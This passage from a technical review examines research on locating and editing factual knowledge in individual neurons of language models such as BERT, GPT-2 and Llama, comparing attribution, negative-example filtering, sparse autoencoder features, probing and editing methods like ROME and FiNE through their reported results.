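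In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, a study of GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) removed the limit of two. They define the distance between two neurons in neighbouring layers as one divided by the weight of their connection, so strongly connected neurons are close. For layers further apart, they add up the distances along the shortest path through the fact's other neurons. They gradually raise a distance threshold so that neurons join into clusters. Of the clusters that stay unchanged over a wide range of thresholds, they keep only those that can produce the answer on their own. They acknowledge that this simplifies the connections inside a transformer.

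They then silenced a fact's clusters one after another. As long as one cluster remained, the answer's probability generally fell by less than 20%. When they silenced the last one too, the probability fell by about 40% to 60%. In GPT-2, this change was much sharper than with clusters from standard methods. In Llama 2, it was only slightly sharper than with the best of these methods, averaging 11.63 against 10.50 on their measure of sharpness.

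The jump is partly due to the selection, since the last step keeps only clusters that work alone. It supports the claim that several sets can each produce the answer. It is weaker evidence about whether the sets also serve other facts. These suppression tests did not measure that, though it matters more for negative examples.

If both claims are true, a negative example can make the remaining neurons look useless. Chen and colleagues give the example of two sets of neurons that both store the dominant variant of COVID-19, where one set also stores the capital of China and the other the capital of the United States. A negative example about China would remove the first set from the candidates. Silencing the second set would then change little, because the first still supplies the answer. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the second set has nothing to do with the fact.

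Attribution has trouble with neurons that can replace each other, even without negative examples, because it scores each neuron on its own. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the answer, silencing one changes nothing, so both score zero and the search misses them. The search can find neurons that only partly replace each other, because each still has a small effect, but it will rank them too low. A search for a fact's neurons should therefore also silence some neurons together, at least in pairs.

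### Neurons or features

If facts are combinations of neurons, it may be better to search for the combinations. Researchers can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few "features" from a long list. Each feature is a fixed pattern across many neurons. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing the activations accurately with as few features as possible. For the invented layer with four neurons, an ideal autoencoder would have six features, one for each pair of neurons.

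*The Knowledge Microscope* compares such features with neurons in Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using facts from PARAREL and autoencoders that Google had already trained. Chen and colleagues first silenced the units that stood out for each fact and measured the relative drop in the right answer's probability:

| Units silenced | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 45% | 43% |
| Features of the feed-forward activations | 73% | 78% |
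| Features of the vector after the feed-forward layer | 85% | 84% |

To test separation, they chose five relations, such as a person's employer and a country's official language, and recorded the neurons and features associated with those facts. They then fed the models 2,591 facts at a time, raising the share from the five relations from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Over that range, the features' average activation rose by 11 to 12 standard deviations and the neurons' by 5 to 7. The neurons were already active when none of the facts came from the five relations. In the smaller model, their average activation did not rise between 60% and 80%, while the features' rose by 3 standard deviations.

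So neurons did distinguish the relations, but less well. But the test shows little about whether neurons or features can tell France from Germany, because a feature for "official language" would do very well even if it responded equally to every country. Chen and colleagues chose groups of relations because each fact activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance.

The effects of silencing features and neurons on the answer also aren't directly comparable. Silencing one feature changes many neurons. The features with the largest effect come from a vector that includes the output of attention and all earlier layers, whereas a neuron belongs to one feed-forward layer. To silence a feature, Chen and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, so reconstruction errors could add to the drop.

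Such errors can be serious. In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) used 40 cities whose country and continent the model could give correctly. Before silencing anything, they replaced the activations after an early layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. This left 95% of the knowledge intact with the best of four autoencoders and almost none with the worst.

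Their main test more directly addresses the problem of separating facts. They copied selected units from a prompt about one city into a prompt about another. Copying the "country" units from Tokyo to Paris should make the model name Japan as the country but still name Europe as the continent. A training procedure selected the best units of each type, and the score was the average accuracy on the two questions. In tests after the same early layer that aimed to change the country, neurons scored 71%, the best autoencoder scored 73%, and the other autoencoders scored between 43% and 59%. With neurons, the model named the right country 96% of the time but the right continent only 46% of the time, so the two facts were far from separate.

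Here "neurons" are the individual numbers in the vector passed between layers, not feed-forward neurons, so the result doesn't directly contradict Chen and colleagues. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) also found autoencoder features no better than these individual numbers in *MIB*, a benchmark covering four tasks and five models. Arora and colleagues found that feed-forward neurons performed as well as autoencoder features for tracing how a model produces an answer, provided both methods used equally few units. Features may still be better for finding facts, but it is too early to give up on neurons.

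Chaudhary and Geiger got by far the best result, 94%, with a third method, which learns new directions from examples of the intended outcome, such as a changed country and an unchanged continent. The training and test pairs used the same 40 cities, which probably helped. Still, the result shows that the two facts can be separated in the model's activations, even though no selection of individual neurons could separate them well. This method also relies on a contrast between facts, but uses it to learn how much weight to give each neuron instead of which neurons to delete.

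### Ranking shared neurons instead of removing them

The fact that neurons are shared is a stronger argument against excluding shared neurons than against localizing facts in general, because a ranking can still show that a shared neuron contributes more to one fact than to most others.

Suppose each neuron in the invented layer scores 1 on every prompt that uses it and 0 otherwise. Neuron A scores 1 for France and averages 0.4 over the other five countries, because two of them use it. Subtracting the average leaves 0.6, and B gets the same result. C and D score 0 for France and average 0.6 elsewhere, so subtraction gives them −0.6. Subtraction therefore ranks the right two neurons first, whereas exclusion with Germany and Japan leaves none. Frequency weighting would also keep A and B. Subtracting the highest score on any negative example would leave both at zero, so this stricter version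 has the same weakness as exclusion.

Chen and colleagues use a ranking to deal with differences between paraphrases. For each neuron, they take the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ over all paraphrases of a fact and calculate

$$CAS = 0.7\,\mu - 0.3\,\sigma$$

They keep the neurons whose value is above 0.3 times the highest value. A neuron that scores 0.10 on each of four paraphrases gets 0.07. One that scores 0.30 on two of them and zero on the other two gets 0.06, so it is kept. A filter that requires a neuron to appear in 70% of the sets would reject it. A neuron that scores 0.40 on only one paraphrase gets about 0.02, which is just below the threshold.

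For inconsistent facts in Llama 3, this selection worked better than two simpler ones when the researchers erased the neurons' weights:

| Neurons erased | Carries over to other paraphrases | Unrelated facts still correct | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one paraphrase | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| From any paraphrase | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Ranked by CAS | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so a large increase means general damage. The ranking kept most of the benefit of using every paraphrase and avoided most of the damage. This result is encouraging for weighting, but it is only indirect evidence on negative examples, because Chen and colleagues weighted neurons by their scores on positive prompts alone and didn't compare the result with Dai and colleagues' filter.

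A good ranking also can't make suppression specific when facts share neurons. In the invented layer, A and B are exactly the right neurons for the capital of France. Silencing them removes "Paris", but the capitals of Germany, Spain, Italy and Japan each need one of the two, so they are lost as well and only Egypt's remains.

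## Do neurons refined with negative examples affect one fact more than others?

To answer this, researchers have to change the refined neurons and compare the effect on the target fact with the effect on other facts. The experiments with QRNCA, which gives less weight to neurons that turn up for many questions, come closest to testing negative examples in this way.

### The closest test so far

Chen and colleagues, who developed QRNCA, tested it on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-2-7B. They used 552 questions from six school subjects, such as biology and geography, and 600 questions in six languages. The language questions cover five relations, such as a person's birthplace or employer. In one, the model must choose whether Sergey Lavrov was born in Montevideo, Bengaluru, Parsons or Moscow. The questions in each set share the same three multiple-choice templates, so for any one question,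 the others serve as negative examples in the same format.

After finding the neurons for a question, Chen and colleagues suppressed or boosted them and recorded the percentage change in the probability of the right answer. They then made the same change while the model answered random questions from other fields. Their measure of specificity is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{|\text{average change on the target questions}|}{|\text{average change on unrelated questions}|}$$

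A ratio of 1 means that the neurons matter as much for unrelated questions as for their own. To see what each part of the method contributes, Chen and colleagues also tested it without the frequency weighting, and with the weighting but without deleting the "common neurons" that appear for more than 30% of the questions:

| Version | Subjects, boosting | Subjects, suppression | Languages, boosting | Languages, suppression |
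|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frequency weighting | 2.5 | 1.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Weighting, common neurons kept | 2.8 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| Full method | 4.4 | 5.6 | 41.2 | 36.0 |

The ratio rises at every step. Without the weighting, suppressing the neurons for a biology question did almost as much harm to questions about other subjects. With the full method, it did more than five times as much harm to the target. (Two of the figures for boosting on languages do not match the averages that Chen and colleagues published, which give about 11 and 36 instead of 10.4 and 41.2. The order stays the same.)

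### How much the filter weakens the neurons

The averages behind the suppression ratios are more informative than the ratios themselves:

| Version | Subjects, target | Subjects, unrelated | Languages, target | Languages, unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frequency weighting | −82.8% | −74.1% | −81.6% | −36.9% |
| Weighting, common neurons kept | −59.3% | −33.6% | −71.5% | −8.4% |
| Full method | −27.7% | −5.0% | −56.2% | +1.6% |

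On school subjects, the full method selected a more specific set of neurons. It reduced the side effects by 93%, but it also reduced the effect on the target by two-thirds, so the neurons it rejected had contributed much to producing the right answer.

A ratio can also become very large because its denominator is close to zero. In the last row, suppression made the right answers to unrelated questions 1.6% more likely, and the ratio ignores the sign. If the change had been 0.1%, the ratio would have been 562 instead of 36, with practically the same side effects. The average change can also be near zero because rises on some questions cancel out falls on others. For languages, boosting the random neurons that Chen and colleagues included as a baseline changed the target answers by 0.08% and the unrelated ones by 0.04%, which gives a ratio of 2.0.

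The last step, deleting the common neurons, looks worse when the two effects are subtracted instead of divided. On subjects, the target fell by 8.7 points more than the unrelated questions without the frequency weighting, by 25.8 points with it, and by 22.7 points after the common neurons were also deleted. On languages, the gap went from 45 points to 63 and then to 58. By this measure, the weighting helps a lot, but deleting the common neurons narrows the gap slightly.

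The boosting figures are harder to use because a probability of 0.90 can rise by at most 11%, while one of 0.01 can rise by 9,900%. Without the weighting, boosting raised the probability of the right answers on school subjects by an average of 2,404%, which is only possible if some of them started below 0.04. On those questions, the model gave the right answer so little probability that it may not have encoded the fact at all.

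The versions also differ in how many neurons they use. Deleting the common neurons cuts the set from up to 20 to an average of 12.9 for subjects and 15.2 for languages. The number of neurons can change the ratio between the target's drop in probability and an unrelated answer's, because neither can fall by more than 100%. Suppose suppressing each neuron halves the target's probability and cuts the unrelated answer's by a fifth. Suppressing one neuron gives a ratio of 50 to 20, or 2.5. Suppressing ten lowers the target by 99.9% and the unrelated answer by 89%, a ratio of 1.1, although each neuron is as specific as before.

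Comparing logarithms of the probabilities avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues published only averages, so the conversion is rough, but for subjects it gives ratios of about 1.3, 2.2 and 6.4. So the improvement probably doesn't come only from using fewer neurons, though a proper comparison would still need equally large sets of neurons.

### Option letters, languages and subjects

The filter has an advantage in this test that it might not have in others. Some of the common neurons promote option letters, and the model has to answer the unrelated questions with a letter too, so filtering out these neurons improves the ratio almost automatically. Chen and colleagues also appear to have drawn the unrelated questions from the same collection they used to count how often each neuron occurs. A stricter test would have counted neurons on one half of the questions and measured side effects on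 the other half.

The result still has some value, because removing neurons that help with any multiple-choice question is a reasonable use of negative examples. But some of the gain may disappear with a prompt such as "The capital of France is ___", which has no option letters. The filter also didn't remove all of these neurons. Chen and colleagues found that some of the remaining neurons in the top layers still represent letters.

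The high ratios for languages may have a simpler explanation. Chen and colleagues translated the templates, so each question comes with instructions in its own language. A neuron that responds to French would be active for a French target question and inactive for the unrelated questions, whatever the fact. Even without weighting, the boosting ratio was 6.5 for languages and 2.5 for subjects.

In both sets, the "unrelated" questions are from another subject or in another language, so they don't include close neighbours such as another biology question or the birthplace of another politician in English. Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments suggests that the neurons also help with such neighbouring questions. They pooled the neurons from all the questions in a subject and used them to answer about 20 new questions in that subject. For each option letter, they added up how strongly its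 probability responded to the pooled neurons, then chose the letter with the highest total. This gave the right answer to 96% of the questions in biology, 89% in geography and 67% in chemistry, close to the model's own accuracy of 96%, 89% and 71%.

Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons reflect the model's reasoning. One would also expect it if many of the neurons belong to a subject rather than a single fact. The three wrong options came from other subjects, so neurons that merely favoured the biology option would have done very well.

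A closer test would be easy to run on the language questions, since each language has 100 questions covering only five relations. A researcher could suppress the neurons for Lavrov's birthplace and check how the model's answers about other people's birthplaces change in the same language.

### Activity on sentences from the web

Dai and colleagues approached specificity from the other side. Instead of changing the refined neurons in BERT, they checked when these neurons are active in text that played no part in the search. For each of 27,738 facts, they collected up to ten web texts that contain both the subject and the answer, and up to ten chosen only because they contain the subject. They blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second, and used random texts as a third group. The table gives the neurons' average activation, along with the result for neurons selected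 by activation alone:

| Text | Refined neurons | Selected by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Random | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The refined neurons clearly distinguish the first group from the other two, but the neurons selected by activation hardly do. Entity neurons cannot explain the difference, because the subject appears in both the first and second groups.

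Relation neurons could explain it, though. The blank stands for a city in a text about France and Paris, but it can stand for any word, such as "the" or "walked", in a text chosen only because it mentions France. A neuron that responds whenever the model has to name a capital would therefore be active in many texts of the first group and few of the second. Dai and colleagues could have tested this with sentences about Germany with "Berlin" blanked out, but they did not include such a group.

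The examples Dai and colleagues give are also consistent with neurons that encode a relation rather than a single fact. For the capital of Ireland, the two texts with the highest activation both describe Dublin as the country's capital and largest city, with values of 6.36 and 5.77. The two with the lowest call it an "iconic destination" (1.27) and a "famed city" (−0.30). All four have the same subject and the same missing answer, so the neurons respond to more than those two words. But they list only two neurons for this fact, and one of them, neuron 1122 of layer 10, is also among those they found for the capital of Azerbaijan and a composer's birthplace. A neuron can evidently be more active on web texts that state a fact and still be shared by several facts.

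### Probing the neurons

A researcher can also test what information the refined neurons contain, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's activations. For example, a probe might learn to tell from the refined neurons whether a prompt is about the capital of France or the capital of Germany. High accuracy would be weak evidence that the neurons encode the fact, since a single neuron that detects the word "France" would be enough to tell the prompts apart.

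Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success can come from the probe itself. They trained probes to assign one of 45 grammatical tags, such as "noun", to each word in a sentence, using the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the probes again. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call this second task a control task, and the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags selectivity.

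| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes perform about equally well on the real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units also learned nearly all the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

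*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to judging probes by control tasks because these tasks reward pure memorising. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but its random tag never changes. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random tags, which would have made it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

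Control tasks have a more basic problem with facts such as capitals. Suppose a probe learns to name the capital from the neurons' activations, and the control task gives each country a different random capital. "Paris" and "Berlin" are only labels to the probe, so swapping them doesn't change the problem it has to solve. Its accuracy would be the same on both tasks, and its selectivity would be zero even if the neurons did encode the capitals. The approach works better for a relation such as a country's continent, where many countries share an answer and the researcher can test the probe on countries it has not seen. But that would test whether the neurons encode continents in general, not whether they encode one particular fact.

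Even a reliable probe cannot show that the model uses the information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, demonstrated this for grammatical properties such as tense and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. The vector that passes between layers contains 768 numbers, which they call neurons and ranked in three ways. Two rankings came from probes. The third, "Probeless", compares a neuron's average activation for, say, past and present tense and puts the neurons with the largest difference first. Comparing positive prompts with negative examples is the same kind of contrast.

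When probes had to predict the property from the top-ranked neurons, Probeless usually came out behind the other two. Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked neurons inside the model, pushing them from their average for one tense towards, and often well past, their average for the other. They counted a change as successful only if the model's word kept its root and changed in the intended way, so "makes" could become "made" but not "prepared". On English tense in the last layer, the results levelled off at these points:

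| Ranking | Neurons changed | Intended changes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 60 | 51% |
| Gaussian probe | 120 | 41% |
| Probeless | 30 | 46% |

In most cases, Probeless made more of the intended changes than the other methods and needed fewer neurons, so judging the rankings by probe accuracy would have favoured the wrong ones. But Probeless also caused more unintended changes. Its simple contrast was good at finding neurons that the model uses, but less good at finding those it uses for nothing else, which negative examples are meant to identify.

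Antverg and Belinkov's results also show that suppressing neurons can fail to reveal their effect. Setting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 to zero changed only 1% of the words, and none as intended. Pushing the same neurons towards the other gender changed 49%, including 37% as intended. So if suppressing the neurons for the capital of France has no effect, it would make sense to move them towards their values for Germany before concluding that they don't matter.

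### Searching with control facts

The methods so far score neurons one at a time and only afterwards find out what the whole set does to other facts. A search can instead take side effects into account from the start. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, did this with several sizes of GPT-2. They trained a mask, a list of which parts of the model to remove, by minimising a sum of four penalties:

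$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{target}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{control facts}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{ordinary text}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{size}}$$

The first penalty is high if the model still knows the target facts after the removal. The second and third are high if its predictions change on other facts or on ordinary text, and the fourth is high if the mask removes a lot. The λs weight the penalties. The control facts serve as negative examples. Most experiments used facts from the dictionary database WordNet that all have the relation "is a", such as "A house is a building", so the control facts share their relation with the targets. The targets are small groups of 11 to 19 related facts rather than single facts.

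Bayazit and colleagues measured the damage by the rise in perplexity on the missing word. In GPT-2 Small, they compared masks over individual weights (the model's parameters) with and without the penalty for control facts:

| Search | Weights removed | Rise on target facts | Rise on control facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without control facts | 0.2% | 21,141 | 1,697.5 |
| With control facts | 1.4% | 378 | 1.6 |

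Without the control facts, the search found weights the model needs for facts in general. With them, it removed seven times as many weights and did almost no harm to other facts, even though Bayazit and colleagues measured the harm on facts the search had not used. The number of weights cannot explain the improvement, because removing more should normally do more damage. The effect on the targets was also much smaller, as with QRNCA. Still, this is the best evidence that including other facts of the same kind makes a search more specific.

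That evidence is about weights, however, and the result for neurons was worse. Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks that removed whole neurons, and compared them with removing the same number of random neurons. On the WordNet facts, removing the chosen neurons raised perplexity by 716 on the targets, from 162, and by 22 on the control facts, from 73. Removing random neurons raised it by 24 on the targets and 8 on the control facts. The chosen neurons were far more important for the targets, but removing them also hurt the control facts more than removing random neurons did. On new paraphrases, the masks over weights again left the control facts largely intact, while the masks over neurons gave erratic results.

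Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the reason, and that individual weights may separate facts more finely than whole neurons can. But when they repeated the search for the same facts from a different random start, the two weight masks shared only 3% to 4% of their combined weights. Each mask therefore identifies just one of possibly a great many sets of weights whose removal suppresses the facts.

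### Benchmarks with a known answer

None of these tests can show whether a search found the right neurons, because nobody knows which ones those are. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, use two benchmarks, one of which has a known answer. In that benchmark, INJ, they write a new piece of information into a small, chosen subset of a model's weights and check whether a search method finds them. The other, DEL, uses text that the model memorised during its ordinary training. The right neurons are unknown in this case, so the researchers remove the neurons that a method has found and measure the effect. The models they tested range from GPT-2 to Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters.

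*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) summarises findings that the methods can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but that removing them often affects other memorised texts too. This resembles the overlap in BERT between the neurons for facts of the same relation, although memorised passages are not the same as facts and can share phrases with many other passages.

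INJ would be a good way to test negative examples. A researcher could write the capital of an invented country into known weights, then search for those weights with and without "The capital of Germany is ___" as a negative example. The test's weakness is that a fact learned from text may be spread over many more weights than the few that hold an injected fact.

### The comparison that is still missing

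Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of single-fact searches with and without negative examples in the same template, using the same number of neurons each time. Recent work uses contrasting examples for other purposes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for instance, uses them to describe neurons in image models. It pairs images that strongly activate a neuron with similar images that don't, and asks another model what only the first group contains. This helps label a neuron that someone has already chosen, but it does not select neurons for a fact.

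The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. For each of a few hundred facts, the researcher would rank the neurons by their average attribution score on the paraphrases, then rank them again by that score minus their score on the negative examples. They would take the top five neurons from each list, suppress each set in turn, and measure the change in the log probability of the right answer on templates not used in the search. They would then repeat the measurement on other facts of the same relation that were not used as negatives, on other facts about the same subject, and on facts with the same answer. Suppressing five random neurons from the same layers would provide a baseline.

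Comparing equal numbers of neurons would not be enough, because QRNCA's filter and Bayazit and colleagues' control facts both weakened the effect on the target. Suppose suppressing the ordinary top five neurons lowers the probability of "Paris" by 40% and of other capitals by 20%, while suppressing the top five after subtraction lowers them by 10% and 5%. Both effects are a quarter as large, so the negative examples have found weaker neurons, not more specific ones. The researcher should therefore also add neurons to the second set until suppressing them lowers the probability of "Paris" by 40%, and then compare the damage to Berlin, Madrid and Rome.

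## Do edits to refined neurons stay confined to the fact?

Suppressing a neuron changes a model's answers only while the researcher intervenes. An edit changes the model's weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer, for example that the capital of France is Rome. Edits are therefore a harder test of specificity. If a neuron also helps the model name the capital of Germany, suppressing it makes "Berlin" somewhat less likely, but editing it may make the model answer "Rome" for Germany too.

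### How researchers judge an edit

Niu and colleagues list three customary measures. Reliability, or edit success, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer. Generality is the same share for paraphrases of the edited prompt. Locality is the share of other facts that the edit leaves alone. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, calculate it from the model's top answers:

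$$\text{locality} = \frac{\text{other prompts with the same top answer before and after the edit}}{\text{all other prompts tested}}$$

If an edit to France's capital changes the top answer on two of 20 prompts about other capitals, locality is 90%. Locality doesn't count changes that leave the top answer in place, such as a fall in the probability of "Berlin" from 0.90 to 0.50. It is also 100% when an edit has no effect, as Pan and colleagues point out, so it means little unless the edit succeeds.

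Whether an edit appears confined to the fact also depends on which other facts the researcher tests. "The capital of Germany is ___" serves as a negative example during evaluation because it shares the edited prompt's relation, but its answer should not change. As in the search, this prompt helps detect relation neurons, while "The official language of France is ___" helps detect entity neurons. An edit can do well on one kind of prompt and badly on the other.

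An edit can also be too narrow. Niu and colleagues cite a test in which researchers edited a model to say that Watts Humphrey attended Harvard instead of Trinity College. The model should then also say that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Editing methods passed tests of this kind about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple paraphrases. Niu and colleagues added two tests of their own, and the methods did even worse on them. In one, a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada must also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". In the other, an edit about what treats a toothache must carry over to "tooth pain". An edit that fails such tests has changed how the model completes a particular sentence, which makes high locality easy to achieve.

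### An early filter with facts of the same relation

Dai and colleagues also used a negative filter when they tried to rewrite facts in BERT. They kept only the refined neurons that a fact shared with fewer than 10% of the other facts with the same relation. With 100 countries, for example, they would drop a neuron found in the refined sets of 15 and keep one found in the sets of five. QRNCA also deletes common neurons, but this filter has a stricter limit and compares only facts with the same relation, so it can remove relation neurons.

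The filter should have removed many neurons, because the overlap in BERT implies that a typical refined neuron appears in roughly 30% of the other facts' sets, three times the filter's limit. Yet Dai and colleagues say they edited about four neurons per fact, as many as an average set contains before filtering. It is therefore unclear how many neurons the filter removed, or whether lower-ranked ones replaced them.

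The edit itself is simple. Dai and colleagues changed each neuron's value vector directly:

$$\text{value}_{\text{new}} = \text{value}_{\text{old}} - \mathbf{t} + 8\,\mathbf{t}'$$

Here **t** is the model's vector for the old answer and **t′** its vector for the new one. To move France's capital to Rome, they would subtract the vector for "Paris" and add eight times the vector for "Rome". They did this for ten facts per relation that BERT knew, with a random new answer of the same type, such as another city. As a control, they applied the same change to equally many random neurons:

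| Outcome | Refined neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Model drops the old answer | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Model gives the new answer | 34.4% | 0.0% |

The choice of neurons clearly mattered. But about half of the facts kept their old answer, and another 14% changed to an answer that was neither the old one nor the intended one.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the edits did little harm to other facts. They measured harm by the rise in perplexity on prompts with the same relation and with other relations. Even the random edits, which never produced the new answer, raised it by 10.1 and 4.3 respectively, so some of the damage seems to come from adding a large vector anywhere in the model. These rises are also hard to interpret because perplexity before any edit varies widely between relations. A rise of 10.1 would be 36% for a person's citizenship, which starts at 28, but less than half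 a percent for a person's occupation, which starts at 2,279.

Dai and colleagues did not report a run without the 10% filter, though one would have been easy to add. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the filter made the edits more specific.

A second experiment used the neurons that the filter rejects. To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their values to zero:

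| Relation erased | Rise in perplexity, this relation | Rise in perplexity, other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 106.6% | 1.1% |
| Citizenship | 36.7% | 4.2% |
| Occupation | 128.2% | 4.3% |
| Place of work | 141.2% | 10.1% |

So neurons that many facts of a relation share seem to serve that relation more than others, which supports removing them before editing a single fact. But this doesn't show that the neurons left after the filter serve only one fact.

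### Changing answers without changing weights

Chen and colleagues, who developed QRNCA, report "knowledge editing" results too, but they only suppressed or boosted activations. They counted how often this flipped the model's answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right:

| Neurons | Subjects, boosting | Subjects, suppression | Languages, boosting | Languages, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
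| Random | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Most active | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Dai and colleagues' method, adapted | 1.4% | 3.8% | 14.3% | 16.0% |
| QRNCA | 12.6% | 18.2% | 16.6% | 24.8% |

QRNCA did best throughout, although its lead on languages was small when boosting. Suppressing its neurons had a strong average effect on probabilities, but editing them flipped at most a quarter of the answers. These results are compatible because the average drop on school subjects would lower an answer's probability from 0.90 to about 0.65, which would still leave it as the model's first choice.

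Niu and colleagues' grammatical neurons in BERT showed the same pattern. Turning a right answer into any wrong one is also less than an edit, because it doesn't teach the model a new fact, and with four options there are only three wrong answers it can give. Chen and colleagues don't report flip rates for the versions without frequency weighting or with the common neurons kept, so the table doesn't show how much the negative examples contributed. It also has no flip rates for unrelated questions.

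### Edits that follow the subject

The best-known editing method, ROME, uses causal tracing to choose a layer, rather than individual neurons, and then rewrites that layer's weights. Causal tracing is activation patching with noise added to the subject. ROME makes its edit where patching at the subject's last token does most to restore the right answer.

Because the noise hides the whole subject, the procedure favours any layer that restores the information that the subject is France. That information helps the model answer questions about the country's capital, language and president. If an edit ties "Rome" to that layer's output for France, the model may answer "Rome" to other questions about France.

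Pan and colleagues used ROME to change the official language of the Soviet Union to Galician in Llama 2, and the model then named A Coruña, a city in Galicia, as the capital. After the same edit, Llama 3 placed the Soviet Union on the continent of "Iberia". After an edit to Prince Philip's citizenship, Llama 2 called him female. Pan and colleagues argue that the design of older benchmarks hid these side effects.

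The hidden problem becomes visible when ROME and two related methods, MEMIT and PMET, face both kinds of test. Zhou, Wei and colleagues, in *Editing Memories Through Few Targeted Neurons*, tested them in GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, a dataset that checks side effects on other subjects with the same relation. Pan and colleagues tested them in GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with prompts that nearly always keep the subject and change the relation:

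| Method | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80.5% | 37.4% to 49.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.0% | 39.5% to 53.2% |
| PMET | 90.0% | 47.6% to 64.5% |

The models differ, so the gaps are not exact, but they are large. MEMIT's edits look almost perfectly confined on one test but change about half of the answers on the other. Someone who checked a France edit only against Germany, Spain and Japan would miss most of the damage.

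### Choosing neurons by what they add to the answer

Pan and colleagues propose a method called FiNE, which edits individual neurons instead. It calculates a score for each neuron and each token t of the old answer:

$$c = q \cdot (W_u W_{\text{out}})_{t}$$

Here q is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt. The second factor is how much the neuron's value raises the logit of t per unit of activation. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 that adds 0.5 per unit to the logit of "Tokyo" scores 1.0. The score needs no gradients, but it counts only the neuron's direct contribution to the answer, not its effects through later layers.

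The method then works as follows:

1. Leave out the last three layers, because changes there damage the model's general use of language.
2. For each token of the old answer, take the five neurons with the highest scores. This gives about 20 neurons per fact.
3. Train a vector to add to each of these neurons' values, so that the model gives the new answer. Training stops when the new answer reaches a probability of 0.9, or after 50 steps.

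FiNE changes fewer than 100,000 parameters per edit in Llama 2, while ROME changes about 45 million. On one benchmark, FiNE's edits succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in all three models. Answers about other facts on the same subject stayed the same in 84.2% of cases in GPT-J, 92.6% in Llama 2 and 90.5% in Llama 3, about twice as often as with ROME. After FiNE's version of the Soviet Union edit, both Llama models still named Moscow as the capital.

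FiNE's drawback was somewhat more repetitive text, and it did less well on relations with several right answers. For example, if a person has two occupations and the edit changes one, the model should keep the other. Llama 2 did so in 65.0% of cases.

FiNE uses no negative examples, and the neurons it selects look very much like answer neurons. To change the citizenship of the actor Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, it selected neurons in Llama 2 that promote "India" and "Indian". In GPT-J the top neuron promotes "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". To change the gender of Jennifer Connelly, it selected neurons that promote "woman", "girl" and "lady". Such neurons are probably active for many other people too. If so, an edit could make the model output Terengganu as the citizenship of other Indian actors.

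Pan and colleagues' tests would hardly have detected this. Only 0.9% of their locality prompts on that benchmark change the subject, and the share is even lower on the other two benchmarks they used. FiNE's high scores therefore show that editing Pooja Hegde's citizenship largely preserves her other attributes, but they don't show whether it also changes other people's citizenship. Other Indian citizens would be the obvious negative examples, because they share both the relation and the old answer.

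### The same neurons with a better edit

Pan and colleagues also tested Dai and colleagues' original editing rule on neurons found by attribution. The edits had success rates of 18.1% in GPT-J, 21.3% in Llama 2 and 17.1% in Llama 3, all lower than the unedited models' scores of 21.5%, 27.0% and 23.1%. The unedited models may have scored this high because they got credit for predicting the later parts of a long answer. Since the edits did not improve the success rate, their locality scores of 74% to 83% are meaningless.

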